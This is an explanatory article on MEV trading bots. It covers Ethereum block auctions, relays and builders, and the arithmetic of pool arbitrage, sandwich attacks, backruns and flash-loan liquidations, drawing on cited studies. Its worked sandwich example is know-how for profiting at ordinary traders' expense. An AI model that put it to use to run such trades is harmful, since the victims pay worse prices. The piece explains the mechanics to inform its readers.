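# MEV searchers and on-chain trading bots as automated earners

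## What is an MEV bot?

An MEV bot is a program that makes money on a blockchain by placing its trades just before or just after someone else's, or ahead of every rival who wants the same bargain. MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. The people and firms who run these bots are called searchers. Most research on them concerns the Ethereum blockchain.

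### Contracts, gas and all-or-nothing trades

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of and update together in batches called blocks. Every update starts as a transaction, a message that an account's owner signs with a secret key. A transaction can send ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, to another account. It can also call a smart contract, a small program that anyone can run and whose code and balances are stored on the ledger. Some smart contracts are exchanges. The simplest decentralized exchange (DEX) is a liquidity pool, a contract that holds two or more tokens and trades them with anyone at prices set by a formula. Each purchase raises the token's price for the next buyer, so two people who submit the same trade a second apart can get different prices, depending on whose trade runs first. Someone has to choose the order in which transactions run, and can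 make money from that choice.

Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the research, give the formal definition. Let s₀ be the state of the ledger and A the set of pending actions. Then

MEV(s₀, A) = max profit(s₀, σ), over all σ in Σ(A),

where Σ(A) contains every ordering of every subset of A. This is a ceiling. Competition, delays, failed attempts and fees keep what searchers actually capture below it.

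The fees are charged per unit of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation. Ethereum's documentation page *Gas and fees* gives the example of a 1 ETH payment, which uses 21,000 units. The base fee is 10 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH) and the sender adds a tip of 2 gwei per unit, so the total is 21,000 × (10 + 2) = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH. The protocol sets the base fee, changing it by at most 12.5% per block depending on how full the previous block was, and burns it, which removes that ETH from circulation. The sender chooses the tip, which improves the chance of early inclusion.

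The sender of a transaction still pays the fee if it fails partway. Flashbots, a research and development organisation that has built much of the software used in MEV, recorded a bot that tried to take the collateral of a failing loan but ran out of gas halfway. The attempt cost about 5.75 ETH, or about $10,000 at the time, and another bot took the collateral.

If a transaction fails, the sender gets back everything except the fee. Ethereum executes each transaction atomically: if one step fails, the network undoes all the earlier ones. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), the paper that gave MEV its name, shows why this suits traders. Suppose a contract buys a token for 2 ETH on one exchange and sells it for 3 ETH on another, within a single transaction. Either both trades go through and the owner gains 1 ETH before fees, or neither does. A trader who works across two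 ordinary exchanges has no such protection and may complete one trade but miss the other. One real case in the paper, from November 2018, probably began with a typing error. Somebody offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times the market rate, and a bot bought the token from someone else and sold it to that buyer in a single transaction.

### From wallet to block in twelve seconds

Ethereum divides time into twelve-second slots, and in each slot one validator, the proposer, may publish a block. Validators are accounts with a deposit of at least 32 ETH, according to the documentation page *Block proposal*. The protocol picks proposers pseudo-randomly and, according to Flashbots' *Block Proposers*, does so one epoch (32 slots, or 6.4 minutes) ahead. Most proposers sell the right to choose a block's transactions to specialists.

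Say slot 99 has just begun, and a user places a large order for a token in a liquidity pool. Her wallet signs the transaction and sends it to an Ethereum node, which passes it to other nodes until copies spread across the network. The order now waits in the public mempool, where anyone can read it. She has offered a fee but hasn't paid anyone yet.

A searcher's bot picks up the order and simulates it on a private copy of the ledger. It calculates that her purchase will leave the token more expensive in this pool than in another. The bot therefore prepares a trade that buys the token in the cheaper pool and sells it in the more expensive one. It combines her transaction and its own into a bundle, which is a group of transactions that must run together in a fixed order or not at all. Ethereum guarantees only that each individual transaction is all-or-nothing, so whoever assembles the block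 must keep the bundle together. The bot sends the bundle with an offer of money called the builder payment, which sources also call a bribe or a tip. In the auction that Flashbots designed, searchers pay nothing for failed bids.

The bundle goes to builders, who assemble blocks. A builder first simulates the bundles it receives to check that they will not fail, as Flashbots' *Quick Start* explains, and then combines bundles and ordinary transactions into the most valuable block it can. Next it bids to have that block published. Bidding for a slot begins when the previous slot begins, according to *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025). Builders therefore bid for slot 100 during the twelve seconds of slot 99, while new orders keep changing what a block is worth.

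Builders send their blocks and bids to a relay, an intermediary that both builders and proposers trust. The relay shows the proposer the bid and the block's header, a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents. It withholds the contents because a proposer who could read them might copy the searcher's trade and take the profit. When slot 100 begins, the proposer signs the header with the highest bid. The relay publishes the full block only after receiving that signature. If the proposer signs a second, rewritten block for the same slot, the protocol can take part of the proposer's deposit.

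Once the block is in place, the protocol burns the base fees paid by the user and the searcher. The user's tip and the searcher's payment go to the builder. From this income, the builder pays the proposer the sum it bid and keeps the rest as its margin. Wu and colleagues describe no payment to the relay. A validator that builds its own block without these intermediaries collects the tips itself.

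Many transactions skip the public mempool. A user can send an order privately to a builder so that no bot reads it in advance. Searchers who trade on price differences between a DEX and a centralized exchange such as Binance do not need to see anyone's pending order, and they keep their own out of the public mempool. Wu and colleagues use absence from the public mempool as one criterion for identifying such trades.

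### How the bidding moved out of public view

In August 2014, before Ethereum launched, an algorithmic trader using the name pmcgoohan warned on Reddit that miners would be able to read pending transactions and insert their own around them. Mancino and Sevim begin their history with this post. Miners, who competed to publish blocks by expending computing power, then had the role that proposers have now.

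Five years later Daian and colleagues showed that bots were already doing this commercially, though they paid miners for position rather than mining themselves. The paper called the value at stake "miner extractable value" and estimated that the simplest kind of arbitrage had brought in more than $6 million in revenue by then. This was a lower bound because it excluded every strategy in which the bot took some risk. The bots competed for each opportunity in what the paper calls priority gas auctions. Ethereum lets a sender replace a pending transaction by sending it again with a higher fee, so two bots that wanted the same trade could outbid each other in the open mempool until a miner closed the block. In one such auction, a bot opened at 25.10 gwei per unit of gas. After 1.6 seconds a rival bid 25.00, and 31 milliseconds later it raised its bid to 28.75. The first bot bid 28.81 after another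 55 milliseconds.

In these auctions, much of the extracted value went to the miner, and losing bidders paid fees too. Flashbots analyzed a winning trade across three liquidity pools that extracted 16.7 ETH, then worth about $19,600. The winner paid 12 ETH of that in gas fees and kept 4.7 ETH, while a losing bidder paid 1.18 ETH and got nothing. Ordinary users also paid more, because the bidding raised gas prices for everyone. Daian and colleagues worried about a worse outcome, in which a past block contained so much extractable value that miners might find it profitable to rewrite the chain to take it.

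"Ethereum is a Dark Forest", an August 2020 essay by Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos of the investment firm Paradigm, brought MEV bots to public attention. The two had tried to rescue money from a faulty contract. A bot with no specific information about the contract copied their transaction, replaced their address with its own, and had its copy executed first. Any profitable transaction in the mempool could be copied in the same way, so both searchers and ordinary users had a reason to want a private route to the miner.

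By its own account, Flashbots released MEV-geth, a modified version of the software that miners ran, in November 2020 and added a relay for bundles in January 2021. Searchers now sent sealed bids, which rivals could not see and so could not narrowly outbid. Mancino and Sevim report that pools with over 97% of Ethereum's mining power were running the system within five months of its release, and 99.9% after eight months.

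Ethereum replaced its miners with validators on 15 September 2022, in a change known as the Merge. Researchers had already changed the "miner" in MEV to "maximal", since the profit belongs to anyone who controls the order of transactions. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, a page in the Ethereum documentation, explains that large pools of validators could afford better extraction software than a person with a single deposit, and that their extra earnings would help them grow even larger. MEV-Boost, which launched 17 epochs (less than two hours) after the Merge, addressed this risk by separating block building from block proposing. A small validator that ran it could sell its slot to the same builders as a large one. Blocks from this market made up over 85% of the total within two months, and over 88% when CVJ.CH's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026) appeared in June 2026.

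MEV-Boost is an add-on, not part of Ethereum's protocol, so its users have to trust the relays. An upgrade called Glamsterdam would write the separation between proposers and builders into the protocol. Frances (2026), in *Ethereum News*, writes that the protocol itself would handle the builder's commitment and the payment to the proposer, although relays might keep some functions. The upgrade has been live on one test network since October 2026 and is due on a second on 15 December. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) gives no date for the main network.

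### Solana and the rollups

Solana, a separate blockchain, has no public mempool like Ethereum's, and neither do rollups, which are cheaper chains that execute transactions themselves and record them on Ethereum. Bots on these chains can't simply read what other people are about to do. On a rollup, a sequencer, usually a single company's server, receives the transactions and tends to run them in order of arrival, at very low fees. Bots therefore send large numbers of speculative arbitrage attempts, most of which fail at little cost, and profit from the few that succeed. On Base and Optimism, two large rollups, contracts of this type used more than half of all gas in the first quarter of 2025 and paid less than a quarter of the fees, according to research that Mancino and Sevim cite. Solana's slots last 400 milliseconds, according to Own Your Mind's glossary entry *Slot*, so its bots have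 far less time to react than Ethereum's. Edmondo Finance's *MEV Fundamentals* notes that a system from the company Jito does work on Solana comparable to an Ethereum builder's.

### The main kinds of bot

The categories overlap, since an arbitrage bot that waits for one particular trade is also a backrunning bot.

- Atomic arbitrage bots buy a token in one pool and sell it in another within a single transaction.
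- CEX-DEX arbitrage bots trade the price gap between a centralized exchange and a decentralized one, in two separate steps.
- Backrunning bots trade directly after someone else's transaction, to profit from the price change it caused.
- Sandwich bots buy just before a victim's purchase and sell just after it, at the victim's cost.
- Liquidation bots repay part of an under-secured loan and receive the borrower's collateral at a discount.
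- Just-in-time liquidity bots deposit tokens in a pool moments before a large trade, earn the trading fee and withdraw at once.
- Generalized frontrunners copy any profitable transaction they find in the mempool and substitute their own address.

### Software with its own purse

No person could approve these trades one at a time. Wu and colleagues attribute about 7.2 million CEX-DEX arbitrages to 19 searchers between August 2023 and March 2025, or about 12,000 a day. Each trade has at most a few seconds between the price gap appearing and the block's deadline. The searchers give the program the signing key and the funds and let it decide each trade. People still choose the strategy and provide the initial funds, and how much other work they do varies.

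MEV bots are relevant to AI because they are software that holds money and earns more of it without anyone approving each trade. They have done this for years with real money, and most of the results are public. No step from mempool to block requires a language model. Ethereum's rules don't depend on who or what is trading. A transaction needs a valid signature and enough ETH for the fee, so an AI system that had both could submit one under the same rules as any searcher.

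## How do arbitrage and sandwich bots make a profit?

Both kinds of bot exploit the way a liquidity pool sets its prices. The examples below use two invented pools that follow the rules of Uniswap v2, a widely used decentralized exchange. Profits are given before gas and the builder payment, which takes most of the money. *Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) found that sandwich bots bid away over 95% of their gains on average.

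### The pricing formula

Pool A holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token designed to be worth one US dollar. The price of ETH in the pool is the ratio of the two, 2,000 USDC. Write x for the pool's ETH and y for its USDC. The contract accepts any trade that leaves x × y unchanged, here at 2 billion, so anyone who takes ETH out must put in enough USDC to restore the product. The contract also keeps a fee of 0.3% of whatever the trader pays in. Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, give the resulting formula. A buyer who spends d USDC gets

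ETH received = x × 0.997d / (y + 0.997d).

Suppose a user spends 20,000 USDC on ETH when the price is 2,000 USDC. She might expect 10 ETH, but she gets 9.872. The fee accounts for 0.03 ETH of the shortfall. The other 0.098 ETH is lost to price impact, because each bit of ETH she takes out of the pool makes the next bit more expensive. Her order raises the price to about 2,040 USDC. In a pool ten times as large, the same order would move the price about a tenth as far.

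The fee stays in the pool and belongs to its liquidity providers, the people who deposited the tokens.

### Arbitrage between two pools

Pool B also holds 1,000 ETH, but 2,100,000 USDC, so ETH costs 2,100 USDC there. A bot spends d USDC on ETH in pool A and sells all of that ETH in pool B, within one transaction. Applying the formula to both trades gives the USDC it gets back:

R(d) = 2,100,000 × 0.997² × d / (2,000,000 + (0.997 + 0.997²) × d).

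The first USDC brings back about 1.044. Each further one brings back a little less, because the bot's own buying raises the price in pool A and its selling lowers the price in pool B. The bot should enlarge the trade until one more USDC in yields exactly one USDC out, which is the point where the derivative of R equals 1:

2,000,000 + 1.991d = 0.997 × √(2,000,000 × 2,100,000) ≈ 2,043,242,

so d ≈ 21,700 USDC. At that size the bot buys 10.71 ETH at an average of 2,028 USDC and sells it at an average of 2,072, for a gross profit of about 470 USDC. Other sizes earn less:

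| USDC spent in pool A | Gross profit (USDC) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 334 |
| 15,000 | 425 |
| 21,700 | 470 |
| 30,000 | 403 |
| 40,000 | 150 |
| 50,000 | −289 |

A bot that spends 40,000 USDC still makes a profit, but it loses money on everything it spends beyond the first 21,700. Above about 43,900 USDC, the whole trade loses money.

The best trade leaves ETH at about 2,044 USDC in pool A and 2,056 in pool B, because two fees of 0.3% would cancel out any gain from closing the remaining 0.6% gap. *Atomic Execution is Not Enough for Arbitrage Profit Extraction in Shared Sequencers* (2024) states that, in general, the best trade between two such pools ends when their fee-adjusted prices are equal. If the initial gap had been under 0.6%, no trade of any size would have made a profit.

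The table also shows that a bot doesn't need to trade exactly the best size. With 15,000 USDC, 69% of the best size, it makes about 90% of the maximum profit. *Pools as Portfolios* (2026) reports the same pattern in a different type of pool, where arbitrageurs traded 54–71% of the optimal size and still captured 81–99% of the profit.

### A sandwich in pool A

If the user's order to spend 20,000 USDC in pool A is waiting in the public mempool, a sandwich bot can place one trade just before it and another just after it.

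The bot first spends 10,000 USDC and gets 4.960 ETH, which raises the price from 2,000 to 2,020 USDC per ETH. The victim's order runs next, and her 20,000 USDC buys 9.774 ETH instead of the 9.872 it would have bought without the bot. Her purchase raises the price to 2,060. The bot then sells its 4.960 ETH for 10,138 USDC, a gain of about 138 USDC.

The victim has lost about 0.097 ETH, worth nearly 200 USDC. The bot gained only 138 USDC of that because it paid the pool's fee twice. The other 60 USDC or so went to the liquidity providers, who earn slightly more from a sandwich than from an ordinary trade. Heimbach and Wattenhofer prove that the bot's profit can never exceed the victim's loss, and they also conclude that liquidity providers collect part of the difference.

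Those two fees also protect small orders. A sandwich is profitable only if the victim's purchase moves the price by more than the fees cost the bot, so sandwiching an order below a certain size loses money even if gas is free. *The Potential of Self-Regulation for Front-Running Prevention on DEXes* (2023) derives this minimum size. In pool A, it is about 6,000 USDC.

### Slippage tolerance

The bot could have bought more than 10,000 USDC of ETH, but not much more, because the victim had set a slippage tolerance. The price in a pool may move after a trader signs a trade and before it runs, so traders set the largest shortfall they will accept, as a percentage of the amount they expect. The victim in the example expected 9.872 ETH and set a tolerance of 1%, so her trade fails if it would bring her less than 9.773 ETH. If it fails, the bot can't sell its ETH at a profit.

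That puts the largest possible first purchase at about 10,140 USDC, which would earn the bot about 140 USDC. With a tolerance of 0.5% the limit drops to about 5,050 USDC and the profit to about 70. Lin, Li and Lai (2026), in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, give an exact formula for a pool without fees. If the victim spends q, her tolerance is τ and the pool holds X of the currency she pays in, the most a sandwich can earn is

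τq(X + q) / (X + τq).

For orders small relative to the pool, this is close to τq, the tolerance times the order size. Here τq is 202 USDC, and the pool's fees account for most of the difference from 140.

If the victim sets no limit, only fees restrict how much the bot buys first. Heimbach and Wattenhofer show that the most profitable first purchase is then finite, because the bot pays more in fees the more it buys. In pool A, that purchase would be about 4.7 million USDC. The victim would receive 0.9 ETH for her 20,000 USDC, and the bot would make about 9,750 USDC.

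Even Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has traded this way. He sold 26,544 units of a little-known token with his minimum set to zero, according to Protos' *JaredFromSubway.eth sandwich attacked Vitalik Buterin*. A well-known sandwich bot sold the same token just before him and bought it back just after, the reverse of the example above. Buterin received 0.00197 ETH, a little under $5. The bot took about 0.002 ETH from the trade, but Protos estimates that gas fees used up all of it.

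If the tolerance is near zero, however, ordinary price movements make the trade fail, and the user pays gas for the failed trade and must try again. Heimbach and Wattenhofer weighed this risk against the risk of a sandwich attack, using data from eight Uniswap pools in January 2021. In the largest ETH-USDC pool, the price moved by about 0.02% on average between blocks, while Uniswap's website suggested a tolerance of 0.5% for every trade. Their method sets the tolerance just low enough that the bot's maximum profit would not cover the fees for its two transactions. At the $4 per transaction that they assumed, this worked for every trade size they tested up to $10,000, but not always at $100,000. The protection weakens when gas fees fall, because a bot can then profit from smaller orders and tighter tolerances.

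### Backruns

A bot can also profit from the user's order without changing the price she pays. If nobody sandwiches her purchase, it raises the price of ETH in pool A from 2,000 to 2,040 USDC. If ETH still trades at 2,000 elsewhere, a backrunning bot can buy it there and sell it in pool A right after her purchase. Lin and colleagues calculate that, without fees, the bot can earn at most q²/(X + q), or 198 USDC for this order. After pool A's 0.3% fee, about 142 USDC would be left. The backrun earns about as much as the sandwich, and the user still gets her 9.872 ETH.

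Mancino and Sevim treat frontrunning and backrunning as the two building blocks of most MEV strategies. A sandwich uses both, while arbitrage and liquidation need only a backrun.

A backrunning bot tries to place its trade immediately after its target in the block, because the first trade to arrive takes the profit. Much arbitrage on Ethereum works this way. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (2021) simulated arbitrage trades as if they had come at the end of the previous block. About 44% would no longer have made a profit, which means the opportunity had arisen within the same block. *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* (2024) identified about 1.2 million backrun arbitrages, and in 79.7% of them the bot's trade came directly after its target. More than twice as many arbitrages in that dataset exploited price gaps from earlier blocks,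 but the share of backruns was growing, probably because searchers were leaving fewer large gaps for the next block.

Hiding an order until it runs can stop a bot from sandwiching it, but does not stop arbitrage afterwards. Lin and colleagues point out that anyone can see the pool's new balances once the trade is done.

### How a bot finds its trades

In the examples the bot already knew which two pools to compare. A working bot has to find them among a large number of pools, most of which offer nothing at any given moment. Seoev, Gremyachikh and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidding Games*, describe how professional searchers do this on Polygon, a low-fee network linked to Ethereum that has a public mempool. Some of them work at MEV-X, a firm in Moscow. Their bot goes through these steps:

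1. It keeps its own copy of the balances of every pool it watches, updates the copy with each block, and listens for pending transactions.
2. It discards transactions that are unlikely to matter, such as those involving blacklisted tokens or carrying too little data to be a trade.
3. It runs the rest on a local copy of the blockchain to see what balances each would leave in the pools.
4. It lists routes through the affected pools that start and end with the same token, and multiplies the prices along each one. Buying ETH at 2,000 and selling it at 2,100 gives 1.05, or 1.044 after fees. If the product is 1 or less, the route cannot make a profit.
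5. For each remaining route, it calculates the most profitable size, checks the result by simulating the whole trade, and picks the route that earns most.
6. It packages its trade to run directly after the target transaction, adds a bid, and sends the bundle.

The bid in the last step is a fixed share of the expected profit. The sizing in step 5 is harder, but *An Empirical Study of Market Inefficiencies in Uniswap and SushiSwap* (2022) notes that each route has only one best size, so the bot can't get stuck on a second-best answer. A formula gives that size directly for pools like A and B, while for some other types the bot has to search for it numerically.

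Bots must complete all six steps quickly. The auction for each opportunity on Polygon stays open for about 250 milliseconds, so searchers write their bots in fast languages such as Rust and C++ and run them at the same site as their blockchain node. They also save time by dropping unpromising routes early. This may lose the best trade, but Seoev and colleagues find that it usually leaves one good enough to bid on. A sandwich bot must also calculate the largest first purchase that the victim's slippage tolerance allows.

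This loop starts from pending transactions, which bots on rollups can't see. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) reports that searchers there mainly study blocks that have just appeared. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) compares two ways of searching on the rollup Base. Some bots find a route on their own computers, then send a transaction to trade along it. Others search within the transaction itself, using a contract that reads the balances of many pools, trades if it finds a profit, and otherwise stops. Between June 2025 and February 2026, bots using the second method accounted for 23% of arbitrage activity but 95% of failed attempts, and used 20% of all gas on Base. During that period, Base began ordering transactions in smaller slices of a block and later raised its minimum fee. Both changes hurt the bots that scanned most widely, because their transactions were bulkier and cost more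 to repeat.

### Who pays for the profit?

People who study MEV usually treat arbitrage as useful and sandwiching as harmful. After the arbitrage above, the ETH prices in pools A and B were 0.6% apart, down from 5%, so the next user would get a similar deal in either. *Do backrun auctions protect traders?* (2024) calls aligning prices this way a vital function. The sandwich made one user's purchase more expensive and gave her nothing in return.

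The bot's 470 USDC arbitrage profit came from the pools' liquidity providers. After the trade, the two pools together hold the same amount of ETH as before, but 470 USDC less. Devorsetz and Herlihy (2026) prove in *Defensive Rebalancing in Networks of Automated Market Makers* that pools in this position could transfer tokens directly among themselves until no arbitrage was left, with at least one pool better off and none worse off. Prices would line up just as well, and the providers would keep what the bot now takes.

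The best-known measure of such losses is loss-versus-rebalancing, which Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, introduced. Suppose ETH rises from 2,000 to 2,100 USDC on a large centralized exchange. Pool A still offers it at 2,000, so arbitrageurs buy from the pool until its price reaches 2,100 as well. Ignoring fees, the pool sells 24.1 ETH for about 49,390 USDC. An investor who held the same tokens and sold the same 24.1 ETH on the exchange at 2,100 would have received about 50,610. The difference of about 1,220 USDC is the providers' loss and the arbitrageurs' gain. (This is CEX-DEX arbitrage, which requires an account at the exchange.)

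For a constant-product pool, the expected loss per unit of time is σ²/8 of the pool's value, where σ is the volatility of the price. If ETH typically moves by 5% a day, pool A, worth about 4 million USDC, loses around 1,250 USDC a day. Ordinary users would have to trade over 400,000 USDC a day in the pool for their 0.3% fees to cover that loss. This is a worst case because the formula assumes arbitrageurs pay no fees. With fees, many small price gaps are unprofitable to close, and *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees* (2023) shows that arbitrage profits are roughly the no-fee amount multiplied by the chance that a trade is profitable.

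Liquidity providers may hardly notice what they lose to arbitrage. In the Uniswap v2 pool for ETH and USDC, Milionis and colleagues found that swings in the price of ETH accounted for over 99.99% of the variance in providers' returns, and fees minus arbitrage losses accounted for the rest.

The objection is weaker for backruns, which loss-versus-rebalancing does not measure. When the user bought 9.872 ETH for 20,000 USDC while ETH traded at 2,000 elsewhere, the liquidity providers gained about 257 USDC from her, 60 in fees and the rest because she paid above the market price. A backrunning bot then takes about 142 USDC of that gain, leaving them about 115 ahead. Without the bot, the next ordinary seller would probably have taken some of the gain by selling ETH to the pool at the raised price.

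The losses from arbitrage fall mainly on liquidity providers whose pool's price lags behind the market. Unlike sandwiched users, they chose to quote prices to anyone and earn fees for it. But if the fees don't cover their losses, they can withdraw their tokens or move to pools that charge more, and ordinary traders then pay for the arbitrage through worse prices.

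## How can a bot trade or liquidate loans without its own capital?

The arbitrage between pools A and B needed 21,700 USDC up front, but the bot's owner could have borrowed all of it with a flash loan. A flash loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. Aave, a lending protocol on Ethereum and several other blockchains, charges a 0.05% fee for flash loans, so the loan would have cost about 11 USDC out of a profit of 470 USDC.

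Flash loans are especially useful to liquidation bots, which must pay off part of somebody else's debt before they receive anything in return.

### How on-chain loans work

Aave doesn't check borrowers' credit, and a lender can't tell from an account address whom to sue if a borrower fails to pay. Aave's loans are therefore over-collateralized, meaning that a borrower must first deposit tokens worth more than the loan. Fan and Sun (2025), in *A Cross-Chain Event-Driven Data Infrastructure for Aave Protocol Analytics and Applications*, compare this to a secured line of credit. Borrowers get money to spend or invest without selling tokens they want to keep.

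The danger for the lenders, who are other users with deposits at Aave, is that the collateral loses value. Aave measures this danger with a number called the health factor:

health factor = value of collateral × liquidation threshold / value of debt.

Aave allows a loan to be liquidated once the debt exceeds a set share of the collateral's value, called the liquidation threshold. Aave's *Health Factor* gives the example of a borrower who deposits $10,000 of ETH with a threshold of 80% and borrows $6,000. Her health factor is 10,000 × 0.8 / 6,000, or about 1.33. If ETH falls by more than 25%, the health factor drops below 1, and anyone may then repay part of her debt in return for the same value of her ETH plus a liquidation bonus.

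Holders of Aave's token vote on the threshold and bonus for each kind of collateral. In May 2023 they backed an 83% threshold for ETH on Ethereum and a 5% bonus for a token that tracks Bitcoin, according to Goverland (2023). Riskier tokens get stricter terms. LlamaRisk, a firm that assesses risks for Aave, lists a 45% threshold and a 10% bonus for the token of Mantle, a smaller network.

The close factor limits how much debt a liquidator may repay at once. In Aave V3 it is 50% as long as the health factor is above 0.95 and the debt and the collateral are each worth at least $2,000. Otherwise it is 100%. A partial liquidation must leave at least $1,000 of both debt and collateral, because nobody would bother to liquidate a tiny remainder.

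Aave takes its prices from Chainlink, a network of computers that collect prices from exchanges and publish the median on the blockchain. Sevim and Torres (2026), in *Signals and Spoils*, explain that a Chainlink feed updates when the market price has moved by a set percentage or a set time has passed. For ETH on Ethereum, these thresholds were 0.5% and one hour in October 2025. A loan can therefore become eligible for liquidation as soon as a new price arrives, and bots compete to liquidate it first.

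Reading prices from a single liquidity pool would be dangerous for a lender. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) models a lender that does this, where a liquidator can sell the collateral token in the pool until its price is low enough to make a healthy loan eligible for liquidation.

### How a flash loan works

The bot's owner first writes a smart contract that contains the whole trade and puts it on the blockchain. The bot then sends one transaction, which runs as follows at Aave:

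1. The bot's contract asks Aave's pool for a loan.
2. The pool transfers the tokens and calls a function in the bot's contract.
3. That function uses the tokens, for example to buy ETH in pool A and sell it in pool B.
4. The pool takes back the loan and the fee. If the contract doesn't have enough to pay, the transaction fails and Ethereum undoes every step, including the loan.

The lender bears no credit risk because either the borrower repays the money with the fee or the loan is undone as if it had never happened. The borrower's identity and assets therefore don't matter. The lender still relies on its own contract having no bugs.

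A borrower can take as much as the lending pool holds, which has also made flash loans useful to thieves, who can briefly control enough money to distort the prices another protocol relies on. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025) cites nine attacks in 2020 that used flash loans to take a total of $49.58 million.

The fee is a flat percentage, since the loan lasts for only one transaction. Borrowing $1 million at Aave's 0.05% costs $500. The rate was 0.09% in 2020, according to *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020), and Aave's token holders can change it. Uniswap v2 offers a variant called a flash swap, in which a liquidity pool sends tokens before it receives payment. *Towards A First Step to Understand Flash Loan and Its Applications* (2020) gives the fee as 0.3%. This is the same as the ordinary trading fee, so an arbitrage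 bot that was going to buy from that pool anyway pays no extra fee.

### A liquidation from start to finish

Suppose a borrower has deposited 60 ETH on Aave and owes 100,000 USDC. The liquidation threshold is 83% and the liquidation bonus is 5%. At the last published ETH price of 2,012 USDC, her health factor was 1.002. Chainlink now publishes a price of 2,000 USDC, which lowers it to 0.996. Since this is above 0.95, a liquidator may repay up to half of her debt.

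A bot borrows 50,000 USDC in a flash loan and repays that much of her debt. At the new price, 50,000 USDC is worth 25 ETH, and the bonus adds 1.25 ETH. Aave's treasury takes 10% of the bonus on most collateral on Ethereum, according to LlamaRisk's *Liquidation Protocol Fee Increase for WBTC, WETH, and wstETH*, which proposes doubling that share for ETH and two other tokens. (Morpho, another lending protocol, takes no share.) After Aave's share, the bot receives 26.125 ETH, worth 52,250 USDC.

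The bot must sell the ETH at once because it owes USDC. Suppose it uses a pool that works like pool A but is ten times as large, with 10,000 ETH and 20 million USDC. The sale brings in 51,958 USDC, and the bot pays back 50,025. If the transaction uses a million units of gas at 12 gwei each, gas costs 0.012 ETH, or 24 USDC. The bot then pays the builder 68% of what remains, the average for liquidations in Adadurov and colleagues' data.

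| Item | USDC |
|---|---|
| Collateral received (26.125 ETH) | 52,250 |
| Pool fee and price impact of the sale | −292 |
| Flash loan repaid | −50,000 |
| Flash loan fee | −25 |
| Gas | −24 |
| Builder payment | −1,298 |
| Left for the searcher | 611 |

The borrower has lost 26.25 ETH, worth 52,500 USDC, to clear 50,000 of debt. Her health factor is back up to 1.12.

The result depends on where the bot can sell the ETH. In pool A, the same 26.125 ETH would fetch only 50,771 USDC, leaving 746 USDC for gas, the builder's payment and any profit. In a pool half the size of pool A, the sale wouldn't cover the loan, so the transaction would fail unless the bot liquidated a smaller amount. A liquidator with 50,000 USDC of its own could have sold the ETH gradually or on a centralized exchange, at the risk that the price kept falling.

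A newer version, Aave V4, makes some liquidations smaller. It went live on Ethereum on 30 March 2026 (The Block, *Aave V4 launches on Ethereum mainnet with 'hub-and-spoke' architecture*, 2026). Aave Labs' *Aave V4's New Liquidation Engine* explains that a liquidator in V4 can usually repay only enough to bring the loan back to a target health factor. With a target of 1.05 and the same 5% bonus, the bot in the example could repay about 30,250 USDC instead of 50,000, and its bonus would fall from 2,500 USDC to about 1,510. The bonus in V4 also starts low and grows as the health factor falls, so a liquidator could earn more by waiting, but a rival may liquidate the loan first.

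### How often do bots use flash loans?

Aave began advertising flash loans in January 2020. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* found 5,616 of them later that year, most for arbitrage and liquidation. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) counted 623 flash loans that liquidators had taken from Aave and dYdX, another early lender. More of the money came from dYdX, probably because it charged less. The study assumed that a liquidation cost $100 in transaction fees, so a liquidator earning a 5% bonus would lose money by repaying less than $2,000 of debt.

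Later data show that liquidators' use of flash loans varies widely between chains. According to *Rolling in the Shadows* (2024), only 5.64% of liquidators on Ethereum used a flash loan, compared with 48.88% on the rollup Arbitrum and 58.95% on Optimism, another rollup. Most liquidators on Ethereum presumably used their own money. Lower gas prices on the rollups may explain part of the difference, since a flash loan adds steps that cost gas.

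Flash loans funded less than 0.3% of arbitrage on Ethereum, but this figure covers only loans from Aave and from Balancer, an exchange that also offers them. It leaves out arbitrage bots that used a flash swap or already owned the few thousand dollars they needed. The low share therefore doesn't prove that arbitrageurs need much capital.

Liquidations are much rarer than arbitrage. *There Will Be Spam* counts 94,788 transactions with liquidations and about 20.5 million with arbitrage on Ethereum, Optimism and Base between September 2023 and July 2025. Most liquidations at Aave happen outside Ethereum. Fan and Sun's data, which run to October 2025, contain 15,774 liquidations at Aave V3 on Ethereum and about 178,000 on five other chains.

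Liquidations tend to be worth more than arbitrages, but the typical one is still small. Adadurov and colleagues recorded 4,759 liquidations on Ethereum in the year to August 2025, which extracted $21.2 million in total. The mean was $4,462 and the median was $157. At the average builder payment, a searcher would keep about $50 of the median liquidation. Most of the money came from a few very large loans, and searchers can't choose when those fail.

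### The crash of 10 October 2025

Many loans failed at once on 10 October 2025, after the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that over $19 billion in leveraged positions was liquidated within 24 hours. That figure covers all crypto markets, and on-chain loans were only part of it.

Sevim and Torres studied 2,986 liquidations at Aave that day on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism. They calculated profits for the ten busiest liquidators on each of the three rollups, and all thirty made money over the day. The most successful, on Arbitrum, made $915,453 from 59 liquidations and spent $6,371 on transaction fees. A single liquidation brought in $488,634, more than half the total. One of the ten on Optimism carried out 37 liquidations and made $421.

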